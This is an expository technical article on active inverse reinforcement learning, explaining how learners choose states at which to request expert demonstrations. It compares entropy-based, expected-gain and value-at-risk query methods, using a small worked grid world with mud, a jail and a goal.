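# Active inverse reinforcement learning and requesting demonstrations at chosen states

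## Learning from demonstrations, and what changes when the learner asks

Active inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which a computer system infers what an expert is trying to achieve and chooses the situations in which it asks the expert to act. It is a form of imitation learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system (the learner) learns a task from the behaviour of someone who can already do it (the expert, usually a person and sometimes a stronger model). In most imitation learning, the expert demonstrates the task in whatever situations come up, and the learner works from those demonstrations. An active learner instead sends queries, each asking for one action or a longer demonstration in a situation that the learner picked or reached. The aim is to use demonstrations efficiently. They take up scarce human time, as Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) point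 out in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and the risky situations in which a system most needs to be reliable may rarely occur in the data that people ordinarily produce.

### A small world with mud in it

Nearly all of this work describes a task as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, the situations that call for an action, and a set of actions. Its transition probabilities give the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. A reward function r assigns a number to each step, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action.

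Here is an MDP with seven cells:

| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | C | J (jail) |
| S | M (mud) | G (goal) | wall |

The learner can move to any neighbouring cell and every move succeeds. Stepping onto G pays 10 and ends the trip. Stepping onto an ordinary cell pays nothing. J has no way out, and entering it costs 1, as does every further move inside it. The learner knows all of this except what mud costs. (Bajgar and colleagues illustrate their method on a larger grid of the same sort, with mud, water and lava of unknown reward, a jail and a goal.)

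A policy π is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities of actions, for every state. Its value V^π(s) is the discounted reward that it collects on average from state s onwards, and V∗(s) is the value of the best possible policy. The Q-value Q∗(s,a) is the value of taking action a now and acting optimally afterwards:

Q∗(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ · E[V∗(s′)]

where E stands for the average over possible next states. Take γ = 0.9 and suppose there are just two possibilities: mud costs nothing, or mud costs 4. The Q-values come out like this.

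| State and move | Mud costs nothing | Mud costs 4 |
|---|---|---|
| S, right into the mud | 9 | 5 |
| S, up and around it | 7.29 | 7.29 |
| B, right | 9 | 9 |
| B, down into the mud | 9 | 5 |
| C, down to the goal | 10 | 10 |
| C, left to B | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| J, any move | −10 | −10 |

Regret is the value lost by following a given policy instead of the optimal one, V∗(s) − V^π(s). A learner that starts at S and goes around harmless mud has a regret of 9 − 7.29 = 1.71. If it wades through harmful mud, its regret is 7.29 − 5 = 2.29.

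### Copying the actions

The simplest way to use demonstrations is to copy them. Behaviour cloning takes the expert's trajectories (its sequences of states and actions) as training examples and uses supervised learning to fit a policy that predicts the expert's action from the state. If the policy outputs probabilities, training raises the probability of the actions the expert took. The learner doesn't need a reward function or a transition model.

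The clone does need the states it meets later to resemble those in its training examples, and its own actions can lead it to states that don't. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, observed that imitation breaks the usual assumption of supervised learning that examples arrive independently from one fixed distribution. Suppose the expert knows that mud carries a penalty of 4 and always walks S, A, B, C, G. The clone then has examples for four cells. If it slips once at B and steps down, it lands in the mud, where it has no example and has to extrapolate. This mismatch between the states in the training data and the states the learner reaches when it acts is called covariate shift.

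Errors compound in behaviour cloning. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes how a deviation takes the learner to an unfamiliar state, where it is less accurate, and the next deviation takes it somewhere even less familiar. In the worst case, the loss in performance grows with the square of the task's length. Low error on the expert's own states therefore guarantees little about the whole task, and *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning for robots, makes this point about every variant of behaviour cloning. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) measured the drift in two software-repair agents built on language models. Their interaction histories diverged further from those of the model whose trajectories they had cloned as the task went on.

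### Inferring the reward

A learner can also infer the purpose of a demonstration. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward function that explains the expert's actions. The learner then plans with that reward, and the policy it would follow given what it has inferred so far is called the apprentice policy. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir argued that the reward is generally the most compact and transferable description of a task, because the learner can compute a new policy from it when the environment changes. Suppose someone walls off cell B. The clone has learned only the route through B, but a learner that has inferred a reward of −4 for mud and +10 for the goal can plan a new route through the mud, with a value of 5.

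Behaviour does not uniquely determine the reward, even when the learner observes more behaviour of the same kind. A large set of reward functions makes the observed policy optimal, a problem Ng and Russell called degeneracy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). The extreme case is a reward that is zero everywhere, which makes every action optimal in every state and is therefore compatible with anything an optimal expert might do. Doubling every reward also leaves the optimal choices unchanged.

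Potential shaping is a less obvious case. Pick any number Φ(s) for each state, with zero at the goal, and replace the reward by

r′(s,a,s′) = r(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If Φ(B) = 5 and Φ is zero in the other cells of the mud world, stepping into B earns a bonus of 4.5. Stepping out of B one move later costs 5, which discounting reduces to 4.5. The two cancel on every trip that passes through B, and a trip that begins at B loses 5 whichever way it goes. Comparisons between moves therefore stay the same, so no demonstration in this world, however long, can distinguish the new reward from the old one. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) gives a version of this result for experts who trade some reward for randomness in their choices: for any value function, some reward function yields both that value function and the observed policy.

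Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, count ambiguity about the reward as harmless if all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same result in the intended use. The ambiguity is mostly harmless for a learner that will act in the same environment as the expert and needs only an optimal policy there. But if the reward is moved to an environment with different transitions, and rewards may depend on the state a move leads to, Skalse and colleagues prove that the inferred reward can be essentially arbitrary wherever the transitions differ. Even in the original environment, demonstrations by an optimal expert leave the reward almost unconstrained in states that the expert never visits.

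### Putting probabilities on rewards

Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced, keeps the competing rewards and gives each one a probability. It starts from a prior p(r), the learner's beliefs before it has seen anything, and adds a model of how an expert with reward r would behave. The standard model is the Boltzmann-rational expert, for whom better actions are exponentially more likely:

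P(a | s, r) = exp(β Q∗(s,a)) / Σ_a′ exp(β Q∗(s,a′))

where the Q-values are those for reward r. The parameter β says how reliable the expert is. At β = 0 the expert acts at random, and as β grows it settles on the best action. Most papers take β as known.

Ramachandran and Amir assume that the expert is pursuing reward (and not, say, exploring) and that its policy stays the same over time. Each action then counts as separate evidence, and the likelihood of a set of state-action pairs D = {(s₁,a₁), …, (sₙ,aₙ)} is a product:

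P(D | r) = P(a₁ | s₁, r) × … × P(aₙ | sₙ, r)

Bayes' theorem turns this into the posterior over rewards:

p(r | D) = P(D | r) p(r) / P(D)

Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) explain in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the likelihood omits the transition probabilities because they do not depend on the reward, so the same factors appear in the numerator and denominator and cancel.

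The learner initially considers the two rewards equally likely and assumes β = 1. The expert goes up from S.

- If mud costs nothing, the probability of "up" is exp(7.29) / (exp(7.29) + exp(9)) = 0.153.
- If mud costs 4, it is exp(7.29) / (exp(7.29) + exp(5)) = 0.908.
- The posterior probability that mud costs 4 is 0.5 × 0.908 / (0.5 × 0.908 + 0.5 × 0.153) = 0.86.

A second "up" at S would bring it to 0.97. The size of these updates depends heavily on the model of the expert. With β = 0.1, the first "up" moves the learner's belief only from 0.50 to 0.55, since an expert that careless might well have gone up by accident.

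A learner can act on a posterior by averaging the reward over it and following the optimal policy for that mean reward. Ramachandran and Amir proved that this policy minimises expected regret over the posterior. After one answer of "up", the mean reward of mud is −4 × 0.86, or about −3.4, so the route through the mud is worth about 5.6 and the apprentice policy goes around it. Going around was already the better choice before the answer, but the answer reduces its expected regret from 0.86 to 0.25.

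The posterior is easy to compute with two candidate rewards, but real problems have a continuum of them, and the posterior generally has no closed form. Older methods had to re-solve a planning problem repeatedly as they moved between candidates. This much computation is a serious problem for an active learner, which has to update its posterior after each answer before it can choose the next question. The 2026 paper by Bajgar and colleagues avoids much of it by approximating the distribution of Q-values first and deriving the rewards from those, which takes far less computation than deriving Q-values from rewards. They report the first Bayesian IRL method that learns from raw pixels, on two Atari games.

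Under the Boltzmann model, a noisy expert can reveal more than a perfect one. The perfect expert shows only which action is best, while the Boltzmann expert errs less often when an error loses more reward, so the frequency of its errors indicates how much reward is at stake. With β known, the learner can detect whether all the rewards have been doubled. Skalse and colleagues show that the only remaining ambiguities are potential shaping and any redistribution of reward among the possible outcomes of a single action that keeps its average the same. But this relies on the expert's errors following the formula, and they caution that human demonstrations are rarely perfectly optimal or Boltzmann-rational. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that other models of the expert, including models of irrational ones, fit into the same framework with a different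 likelihood.

### What passive demonstrations leave out

Suppose most of the expert's trips begin at C, next to the goal. With β = 1, the expert steps straight down on 87% of them. The Q-values at C are identical in both columns of the table, so that step is equally likely whether or not mud carries a penalty, and no number of these direct trips changes the learner's odds on the mud. Only the occasional trip that strays to B gives the learner evidence about mud.

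By contrast, consider one query at S. If the expert answers "up", the learner becomes 86% confident that mud is costly. If the expert answers "right", the learner becomes 90% confident that mud is harmless. Averaged over the two answers, expected regret from S falls from 0.86 to 0.24. The expert who keeps starting at C isn't making a mistake, but has no way of knowing what the learner is still unsure about.

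The best query also depends on the purpose of the learning. Bajgar and colleagues (2025) distinguish two aims. Someone studying the motives of mice in a maze wants to know the reward itself, and would keep asking until the estimated penalty for mud is precise. Someone who wants a good apprentice policy can stop much sooner, because the best route from S is the same whether the penalty is 4 or 6.

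### Three meanings of "a chosen state"

Papers on active imitation differ in what they let the learner choose.

**The learner can name any state**, even one nobody has visited, and the expert gives the right action for it. The first active IRL algorithm, from 2009, worked this way, and *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) mentions later learners that can ask at any moment about any of finitely many states. This freedom can be a disadvantage, because the learner does not know which states the expert's behaviour leads to. *Active Imitation Learning via Reduction to I.I.D. Active Learning* (2012) reports that a learner that assumes some distribution over states tends to ask about states the expert rarely or never enters, and that this led to poor performance in its experiments. The jail is such a state, because a competent expert almost never enters it, and every move inside it is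 equally good. Isolated states can also be awkward for people to label. Driving requires a new action every moment, and the 2025 paper by Bajgar and colleagues suggests that a person would rather drive in a simulator for a few minutes than label a series of disconnected stills.

**Starting the expert at a chosen state.** Here the learner chooses only where a demonstration begins, and the expert continues from there. The 2025 and 2026 papers by Bajgar and colleagues both use this setting. One request yields several actions. If the expert starts at S and walks A, B, C, G, the posterior probability that mud costs 4 rises to 0.95, compared with 0.86 after the first move alone. However, the learner can't control where the expert goes after the first state, and someone must be able to place the expert at the chosen start, which is easy in a simulator but may be dangerous or impossible on a road.

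**Asking only in states the learner has reached.** The learner acts, and the expert labels some or all of the states it visits. DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), the algorithm of Ross and colleagues, collects its labels this way. *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (2025) frames the choice of queries as a rule for picking time steps within the learner's own episodes. Nobody has to reset the world, and the labels are on-policy, meaning that they fall in states the learner's own behaviour leads to, which are exactly the states that behaviour cloning misses. However, the learner has to reach a state before it can ask about it, so it must step into the mud to find out what to do there. Being able to ask also doesn't help with states it has never visited, where, as *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) emphasises, it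 has no knowledge of what the expert would do. A learner that starts its trips at C and walks straight to the goal never gets to ask about S.

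## Asking where the expert's action is most uncertain

A learner that can ask about any state scores the states with an acquisition function and queries the one with the highest score. *Active Learning for Reward Estimation in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lopes, Melo and Montesano, 2009) proposed the first acquisition function for IRL. The learner asks for the expert's action at the state where the predicted action varies most across the rewards that are still plausible.

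### From sampled rewards to a question

Each round of the algorithm goes as follows.

1. Draw a sample of reward functions from the posterior.
2. For each sampled reward, compute the Q-values and turn them into an expert policy with the Boltzmann formula.
3. Take one state and one action. Each sampled policy gives that action some probability. Sort these probabilities into K equal bins between 0 and 1.
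4. Compute the entropy of the resulting histogram. Entropy measures spread: it is 0 if every policy falls into the same bin, 1 bit if the policies divide evenly between two bins, and higher if they scatter over more.
5. Average the entropy over the actions available in the state.
6. Ask the expert what to do in the state with the highest average, add the answer to the data and go back to step 1.

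If μ_sa(k) is the share of sampled policies whose probability for action a in state s lands in bin k, the score of a state with |A| actions is

H(s) = −(1/|A|) Σ_a Σ_k μ_sa(k) log₂ μ_sa(k)

Suppose that in one round in the mud world, the learner has drawn four rewards, with mud penalties of 0, 2, 4 and 6, and uses β = 1 and ten bins. At S, the four policies go up with probability 0.15, 0.57, 0.91 and 0.99. The last two share a bin, so the histogram for "up" has shares of ¼, ¼ and ½, and its entropy is 1.5 bits. The histogram for "right" has the same shares, so S scores 1.5. B comes second with 1.27. C scores 0 because the mud penalty doesn't affect any move there.

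The learner therefore asks about S. If the expert answers "up", the weights on the four rewards become 0.06, 0.22, 0.35 and 0.38. S's score drops to 1.06 and B's to 0.81, so the learner asks about S again. This is reasonable with a Boltzmann expert, since the first "up" might have been an error.

In *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Melo and Lopes, who had helped develop the 2009 method, call it aggressive because it searches all the states for a highly informative question. A "mellow" learner waits for situations to come along and asks about any that it finds at all informative. They also mention a very similar algorithm from 2011, imitation query-by-committee, whose main addition is a notion of bad states that the learner should avoid during the task. Their successor to the 2009 method repeatedly halves the set of candidate rewards.

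### Uncertain rewards, settled actions

The central point of the 2009 paper is that a learner can be uncertain about the reward without being uncertain about the expert's action. In the example, penalties of 4 and 6 are different rewards, but the expert goes up from S more than nine times in ten under both, and the algorithm treats the two predictions as the same.

Suppose more answers have left the learner with only three candidate reward functions, in which the penalty for mud is 4, 6 or 40. The penalty is uncertain by a factor of ten, but in every cell each action's probabilities under the three candidates fall into a single bin. Every score is therefore 0, and the learner has no state left to query. A learner that scored states by its uncertainty about the reward would keep querying.

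The querying might never end, because no answer can separate rewards that differ only by potential shaping. Such rewards produce identical policies, which always fall in the same bin, so the difference between them doesn't affect the 2009 score.

In a workshop paper, *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) tested a learner that targeted uncertainty about values by requesting demonstrations from the state whose Q-values had the highest entropy. In a 6×6 grid with mud, water, lava and a jail, it did better at first than choosing states at random, but then did worse because it kept returning to states whose uncertainty no demonstration could reduce. In a 7×7 grid with a random reward in each cell, it had no advantage over random choice even at the start.

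However, knowing the best actions in one environment may not tell the learner the best actions in another. If B is walled off, the learner should wade through the mud when the penalty for mud is 4. When the penalty is 40, that trip is worth −31, and the learner would do better to move back and forth between S and A forever. A learner that stopped asking when its scores reached 0 wouldn't know which to do. The policy score therefore suits someone who wants an apprentice for this particular environment, but it is a poor fit for someone studying mice in a maze.

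### The cost of sampling, and a gradient shortcut

Most of the computation goes into sampling from the posterior, which the learner must repeat after every answer. In Bajgar and colleagues' experiments on PAC apprenticeship learning, one round of sampling on a single processor thread took about 5 seconds for a 6×6 grid and up to about 5 minutes for a 10×10 grid. Scoring the states afterwards took negligible time for every acquisition function they tried.

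Lopes and his co-authors also had a cheaper way to estimate the reward. As Melo and Lopes describe it, the 2009 paper is one of several that gave up the full posterior and used a simple gradient method to find the single reward that makes the demonstrations most likely. The learner starts from some guess at the reward and repeatedly changes it in the direction that raises the log-likelihood. For a Boltzmann expert, one observed action a in state s contributes

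∂ log P(a | s, r)/∂r = β [ ∂Q∗(s,a)/∂r − Σ_a′ P(a′ | s, r) ∂Q∗(s,a′)/∂r ]

The bracket compares how much a change in the reward would raise the value of the action the expert took with how much it would raise the value of the expert's actions on average. In the mud world, suppose the expert answers ten queries at S with nine "ups" and one "right". The gradient moves the penalty for mud towards about 3.9, where "up" has a probability of 0.9. But if all the answers are "up", a higher penalty always fits slightly better, and the estimate grows without limit unless a prior or a bound stops it.

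A single reward estimate also can't be used to rank states for questions. It gives only one policy, so every histogram has a single occupied bin and every state scores 0. The gradient can replace the search for a good reward, but the learner still needs a spread of rewards or policies around its best estimate to choose where to ask.

### The same idea with subgoals

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling* (Šošić, Rueckert and colleagues, 2018) uses uncertainty about the expert's action in a different kind of model. The model explains the expert's behaviour with a set of subgoals, each applying in its own part of the state space, and infers the number of subgoals from the data. Averaging over the possible subgoals gives a predicted probability for every action in every state.

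Their test used random MDPs with 100 states and 10 actions. The simulated expert took the best action with probability 0.9 and otherwise a random worse one. The learner began with one answer at a random state and then chose its own queries by one of three scores:

- the entropy of the predicted action probabilities
- one minus the probability of the likeliest action
- the gap between the two likeliest actions, where a smaller gap ranks higher.

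Over 200 runs, all three needed fewer answers than random querying to learn a good policy. This is decent evidence that asking where the action is uncertain helps, at least with simulated experts in small worlds. The advantage should grow with the size of the world if only a few states are informative. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active IRL* (2025), the journal version of the PAC paper, points out that in an n×n grid with a fixed number of useful states, random querying takes on the order of n² attempts to find them all, while the number of attempts for a learner that targets them doesn't depend on n.

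The 2009 learner and the subgoal learner of Šošić and colleagues measure entropy differently. The 2009 learner measures how much the candidate policies differ from one another. The subgoal learner averages its candidates into one prediction and measures how evenly that prediction spreads over the actions. An even spread can mean that the candidates disagree, or that they all predict that the expert will choose more or less at random. Exact ties between actions are unlikely in random MDPs, so the experiment contained few cases that would reveal the difference between the two measures.

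### The jail

Kweon, Hwang and Park (2023), in *Trajectory-Based Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Learning from Demonstration*, extended the averaged kind of entropy from single actions to whole demonstrations. Their learner chooses where the expert starts. For each possible start s₀ it predicts the demonstration that would follow and adds up the entropy along the way:

score(s₀) = E[ Σ_t H(π̂(· | s_t)) ]

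where π̂ is the expert's policy averaged over the posterior and s₀, s₁, … are the states the demonstration passes through.

This goes wrong, for example, if the jail in the mud world has four moves that all leave the agent there. With the same four candidate penalties as before, the two kinds of entropy rank the cells as follows.

| Cell | Disagreement between policies (2009), bits | Entropy of the averaged action, bits |
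|---|---|---|
| S | 1.50 | 0.93 |
| B | 1.27 | 1.12 |
| A | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| M (mud) | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| C | 0 | 0.56 |
| J (jail) | 0 | 2.00 |

In the jail, every candidate reward makes the four moves equally good, so every candidate policy gives each move a probability of ¼. Because the policies agree, the 2009 score is 0, but the entropy of the averaged policy is log₂ 4 = 2 bits, the maximum for four moves.

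No other cell can score as high as the jail, because each has at most three moves and is therefore limited to log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits per step, whatever the learner believes. Summing along the demonstration widens the gap, since a demonstration that starts in the jail stays there and adds 2 bits at every step. So the learner asks for a demonstration from the jail. The expert's moves there are equally likely under every reward, so the demonstration leaves the posterior and all the scores unchanged, and the learner asks for another one from the jail.

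Bajgar and colleagues ran this experiment on their 6×6 grid, where the expert can move in four directions or stay put. The method of Kweon and colleagues always chose the jail and learned nothing useful. Bajgar and colleagues propose two replacement scores based on expected information, which led to an optimal policy within 10 queries in all 16 runs.

Bajgar and colleagues show that the problem also arises in less extreme cases than the jail, such as a tie between three equally good actions. If the learner knows that three actions tie and that any others are far worse, the entropy of the expert's predicted action is about 1.58 bits. In a state where one of two actions is clearly best but the learner has no information about which, the entropy is at most 1 bit, so the learner chooses the state with the tie. The single-action version of the method also tends to choose terminal states, where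 the task is over and no action has any effect, if the learner may ask about them.

Their random 8×8 grid had no jail, but the method still stopped improving much after about 50 queries because it kept querying states with several similarly good actions. In their workshop paper, Bajgar and colleagues found the same pattern on the 7×7 grid, where the method beat random queries early on and then levelled off. They explain that much of the remaining entropy may come from the randomness of a Boltzmann expert, which further answers can't remove. In cell C, for example, the learner already knows everything that matters, but the expert still goes the wrong way 13% of the time, so the entropy stays at 0.56 bits however often the learner asks.

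*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active IRL* objects that summing scores along the trajectory ignores the overlap in information between different states and counts a state again each time the demonstration returns to it. Repeat visits to a state usually provide less information than the first.

The jail example is therefore a decisive objection to the 2023 method. It does not affect the 2009 method, because that method checks whether the policies agree. Bajgar and colleagues criticise the 2009 method with a separate example.

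### The two-state counterexample

Bajgar and colleagues object that the 2009 score ignores whether an answer could improve the apprentice policy. A learner may know which action is best and still be unsure how often the expert would choose it. Their example has two states, s₀ and s₁, with two actions each, and sets β = 2.

In s₁, action a₂ gives a reward of 1 and action a₁ gives a reward of either 5 or 7, with equal probability. The learner should take a₁ in either case, so asking for the expert's action there isn't useful. In s₀, each action gives a reward of 3 with probability 0.9 and 2 with probability 0.1, so the learner doesn't know which action is better, or whether they tie.

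If each state is a one-step decision, the reward is the whole Q-value, and with two actions the Boltzmann formula reduces to

P(a₁) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2 × lead of a₁ over a₂))

Treating the two rewards in s₀ as independent gives these cases.

| State | Lead of a₁ | Probability of this case | P(a₁) |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₀ | +1 | 0.09 | 0.881 |
| s₀ | 0 | 0.82 | 0.500 |
| s₀ | −1 | 0.09 | 0.119 |
| s₁ | +4 | 0.50 | 0.99966 |
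| s₁ | +6 | 0.50 | 0.999994 |

Now count every distinct value of P(a₁) as a separate outcome and compute the entropy:

- for s₀, −0.82 log₂ 0.82 − 2 × 0.09 log₂ 0.09 = 0.860
- for s₁, −2 × 0.5 log₂ 0.5 = 1.0

These are the two scores that Bajgar and colleagues report. The learner would ask about s₁, where it already knows what to do.

But this calculation leaves out the bins. In s₁, the two possible values of P(a₁) differ by about 0.0003. Both exceed 0.999, so with ten bins they fall in the top bin, and the corresponding values for a₂ fall in the bottom one. The score of s₁ is therefore 0. In s₀, the values 0.881, 0.500 and 0.119 fall in three different bins, so the score stays at 0.860 and the learner correctly asks about s₀. It would take almost 3,000 equal bins to separate the two values in s₁ and restore the published result.

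The 2009 method depends heavily on its bins. Suppose the learner draws 1,000 rewards from a continuous posterior. Almost every reward will give a slightly different probability for each action in almost every state. If the learner counted each distinct probability as a separate outcome, nearly all states would get the maximum score of log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, and the ranking would be useless. The bins group similar probabilities together, so small differences mostly don't raise the score.

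The counterexample as printed therefore fails against the 2009 score, but the criticism still holds, because a small change to the numbers brings the problem back. If a₁ in s₁ gives a reward of 1.3 or 2, and a₂ still gives 1, the best action is as certain as before, but P(a₁) is now 0.646 or 0.881. These values fall into different bins, so s₁ scores 1.0 against 0.860 for s₀, and the learner asks about s₁ even though it already knows the best action there.

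The difference is the size of the lead. With β = 2, two actions and ten bins, any lead above about 1.1 puts P(a₁) over 0.9, so all rewards that give such a lead fall in the top bin. The binned score can go wrong in this way only where the best action is known and its lead is small enough that the expert fairly often chooses the other action. This fault is narrower than the printed example suggests, but it could well be common in worlds where many actions are almost equally good.

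The experiments in the same paper are a fairer test, because here Bajgar and colleagues used the binned entropy, with ten bins. On the random 8×8 grids, with one action per query and β = 2, the 2009 method ended with more regret and more uncertainty about the reward than either of their information-based scores. This is evidence against the method regardless of the two-state example, but it comes from 16 random grids of one type and from simulated experts who follow the Boltzmann formula exactly.

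The score also doesn't measure how much reward a wrong action would lose, and finer or coarser bins would not fix this. In the mud world with two equally likely penalties, 0 and 4, S scores 1 bit, and choosing the wrong route from there loses 1.71 or 2.29. If the two penalties are instead 1.6 and 1.8, the best route still depends on which is true, and the probability of "up" is 0.47 in one case and 0.52 in the other. The edge between two bins happens to be at 0.5, so S again scores 1 bit, although the wrong route now loses at most 0.11.

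## Asking where a mistake would cost most or an answer would teach most

A learner can account for how harmful mistakes would be by scoring each query on how much reward the answer is likely to bring. *Comparing Action-Query Strategies in Semi-Autonomous Agents* (Cohn, Durfee and Singh, 2011) develops such a score for an agent that acts for a human operator and can ask what the operator would do in any state, including states the agent may never reach.

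### The expected gain from an answer

Suppose the learner is in state c and is considering a query at state s. For each answer a that the expert might give, the learner

1. updates its posterior as if the expert had given that answer
2. plans a new apprentice policy π′ for the mean reward of the updated posterior
3. computes how much more π′ is worth than the present policy π, starting from c and valuing both under the updated mean reward.

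It then averages over the answers, weighted by how likely each one is:

gain(s) = Σ_a P(a | s) [ V^π′(c) − V^π(c) ]

Cohn and colleagues call this expected myopic gain. "Myopic" means that the score looks ahead to one answer and no further.

In the mud world with β = 1, suppose the penalty is equally likely to be 0 or 4. The learner is at S, and its policy goes around the mud. If the expert answers "up", the policy stays the same, so the learner gains nothing. If the expert answers "right", with probability 0.47, the learner becomes 90% confident that mud is harmless and switches to the route through it, which is now worth 8.61, compared with 7.29 for the route around. The expected gain at S is therefore 0.47 × 1.32 = 0.62. A query at B is worth 0.37, and a query at C or in the jail is worth nothing. If the two possible penalties are 1.6 and 1.8, a query at S is also worth nothing, because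 one answer from a noisy expert can't change the route. Even full knowledge of the penalty would be worth less than 0.05. The 2009 entropy score was 1 bit for both pairs.

This is a version of the expected value of information, a much older idea. *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (2019) cites work on it from 1984 and defines it as how much an answer is expected to increase the utility of the best recommendation. *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (2023) applies it to asking which of two actions a person prefers in the current state. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies it to language-model assistants that must decide whether to ask the user something or act at once.

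Cohn and colleagues compared expected gain with the 2009 entropy method and with random queries in Puddle World, a 21×21 grid with two hidden sources of reward, each either good or bad. The learner started in a corner with 2,500 candidate reward functions and asked five questions of a simulated expert who always acted optimally. Expected gain did best after one query at every discount factor. It is the optimal criterion for a single query, so it must do best on average. After the first query, the results depended on the discount factor.

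| Discount factor γ | Result over the sequence of queries |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | Expected gain clearly ahead throughout; entropy no better than random |
| 0.9 | Expected gain ahead of entropy for queries 2 to 4 |
| 0.99 | Entropy ahead for queries 4 and 5 |
| 0.999 | Expected gain ahead again |

At a discount factor of γ = 0.2, only rewards near the start matter, so the expected-gain learner asked about states near the start. The entropy learner asked wherever the action was uncertain, even far from the start. The losses were tiny, below 0.001. At γ = 0.999, the learner will spend so long near the goal that briefly entering the puddle on the way hardly matters, and the expected-gain learner asked about the goal region. At γ = 0.99, the expected-gain learner had neither effect to exploit.

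### Looking one answer ahead

The result at γ = 0.99 shows that the best next question need not belong to the best set of questions. A more serious failure occurs when no single answer can change the policy but several together could. This happens in the mud world when β = 0.1 and penalties of 0 and 4 are still equally likely. The learner should wade through the mud only if it is more than 57.3% confident that mud is harmless. The most favourable single answer, a step down into the mud at B, raises its confidence from 50% to only 56.9%. Every query therefore has an expected gain of exactly zero, although two answers of "right" at S would change the route.

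*Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* suggests using the expected value of information to decide when to stop asking. With an expert this unreliable, a learner that stopped when that value was zero would never ask anything, and its expected regret from S would stay at 0.86. Cohn and colleagues acknowledge that the criterion ignores later queries, but planning a whole sequence of queries is intractable.

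The score also takes a lot of computation, because for each state it considers, the learner must plan a new policy for every possible answer. Cohn and colleagues reduced this work by using a finite list of rewards and computing the value functions in advance, but scoring a query still took about 200 times as long as with the entropy method.

They measured the effect of this in a simulated highway task with infinitely many states and 1,000 candidate rewards, where each method could only score a random sample of possible queries. With little time per query, the entropy learner chose better because it could examine far more candidates. Expected gain overtook it at 3 seconds or more per query. A hybrid ranked 16 random candidates by entropy score, then computed the expected gain of the top ones until time ran out. It did at least as well as either method at every time limit.

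Over a sequence of queries at about 2 seconds each, entropy with 400 candidates beat expected gain with only 2, and the hybrid beat both. With larger samples, expected gain and the hybrid continued to improve, but entropy did not. More candidates should help any score that ranks them correctly, so this is good evidence that the entropy score is useful for filtering candidates but poor for making the final choice.

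### Guarding against a large loss

Expected gain is an average, so a rare disaster and a frequent small loss can count the same. Brown, Cui and Niekum (2018), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a robot to ask for help where its learned policy might do very badly. Their method, ActiveVaR, takes its name from value-at-risk, a measure used in finance. The α-value-at-risk of a state is the loss that the learner is α confident of not exceeding if it starts there:

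VaR_α(s) = the smallest z for which P( V∗(s) − V^π(s) ≤ z ) ≥ α

The learner samples rewards from the posterior and uses the optimal policy for the single likeliest reward as its apprentice policy π. For each state, it calculates the regret of π under every sampled reward and takes the α-quantile, typically with α = 0.95. It requests the expert's action in the state with the highest quantile and repeats this until the highest quantile falls below a threshold. The threshold can be a percentage of the optimal value, so a user can have the learner stop once it is 95% confident that π loses no more than 5% of that value. Brown and colleagues point out that the 2009 entropy score has no stopping point with a comparable meaning.

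Suppose the penalty for mud is 1 with probability 0.9 and 40 with probability 0.1. Under the most likely reward, the best route from S goes through the mud. If the penalty is 40, this route is worth −31 and the best route is worth 7.29, so the regret is 38.29. The probability of this regret is above 5%, so the 0.95-value-at-risk at S is 38.29. From every other cell, the learner's route is best under both rewards and the value-at-risk is 0, so the learner asks about S.

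If the chance of the high penalty falls to 4%, the value-at-risk drops to 0 everywhere and the learner stops asking, though it still plans to wade. Its expected regret from S is 1.53, compared with 0.68 for going around. A quantile does not measure the size of the losses beyond it. The user can raise α, but the learner then needs more samples to estimate the tail, and some rare loss can always lie beyond the new quantile. Basing the apprentice on the most likely reward makes the problem worse, because the policy that is best for the mean reward would have gone around in both cases. Brown and colleagues note that their method works with other choices of policy.

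In 8×8 grids with 48 random features, ActiveVaR reduced regret faster than the entropy method and random queries. An example in a smaller grid suggests why. Both methods first queried the same cell. The entropy method then queried another cell next to a blue feature, although the answer couldn't improve the policy because every route from that side of the grid had to cross blue. ActiveVaR instead queried a cell next to a yellow feature, which a route could avoid.

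Brown and colleagues also tested a version of ActiveVaR in which the robot performs a short trajectory from the riskiest state and a person marks the good and bad parts. They compared it with an information-based method that *Active Reward Learning from Critiques* (Cui and Niekum, 2018) introduced for this kind of query. The robot learned more per query with the information-based method, but choosing each query took 866 seconds, compared with 0.01 seconds for ActiveVaR. For a person waiting beside a robot, that delay matters more than answering a few extra questions.

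The advantage over random queries was small in this experiment. Brown and colleagues attribute this to the dense features, which made almost any question informative. In a grid with a barrier, random queries took an average of 3.45 times as many demonstrations as the active method to bring the worst loss from any starting state below 0.01. The grid was chosen to highlight the method's strengths, so the result shows how large the saving can be but is weak evidence about a typical task.

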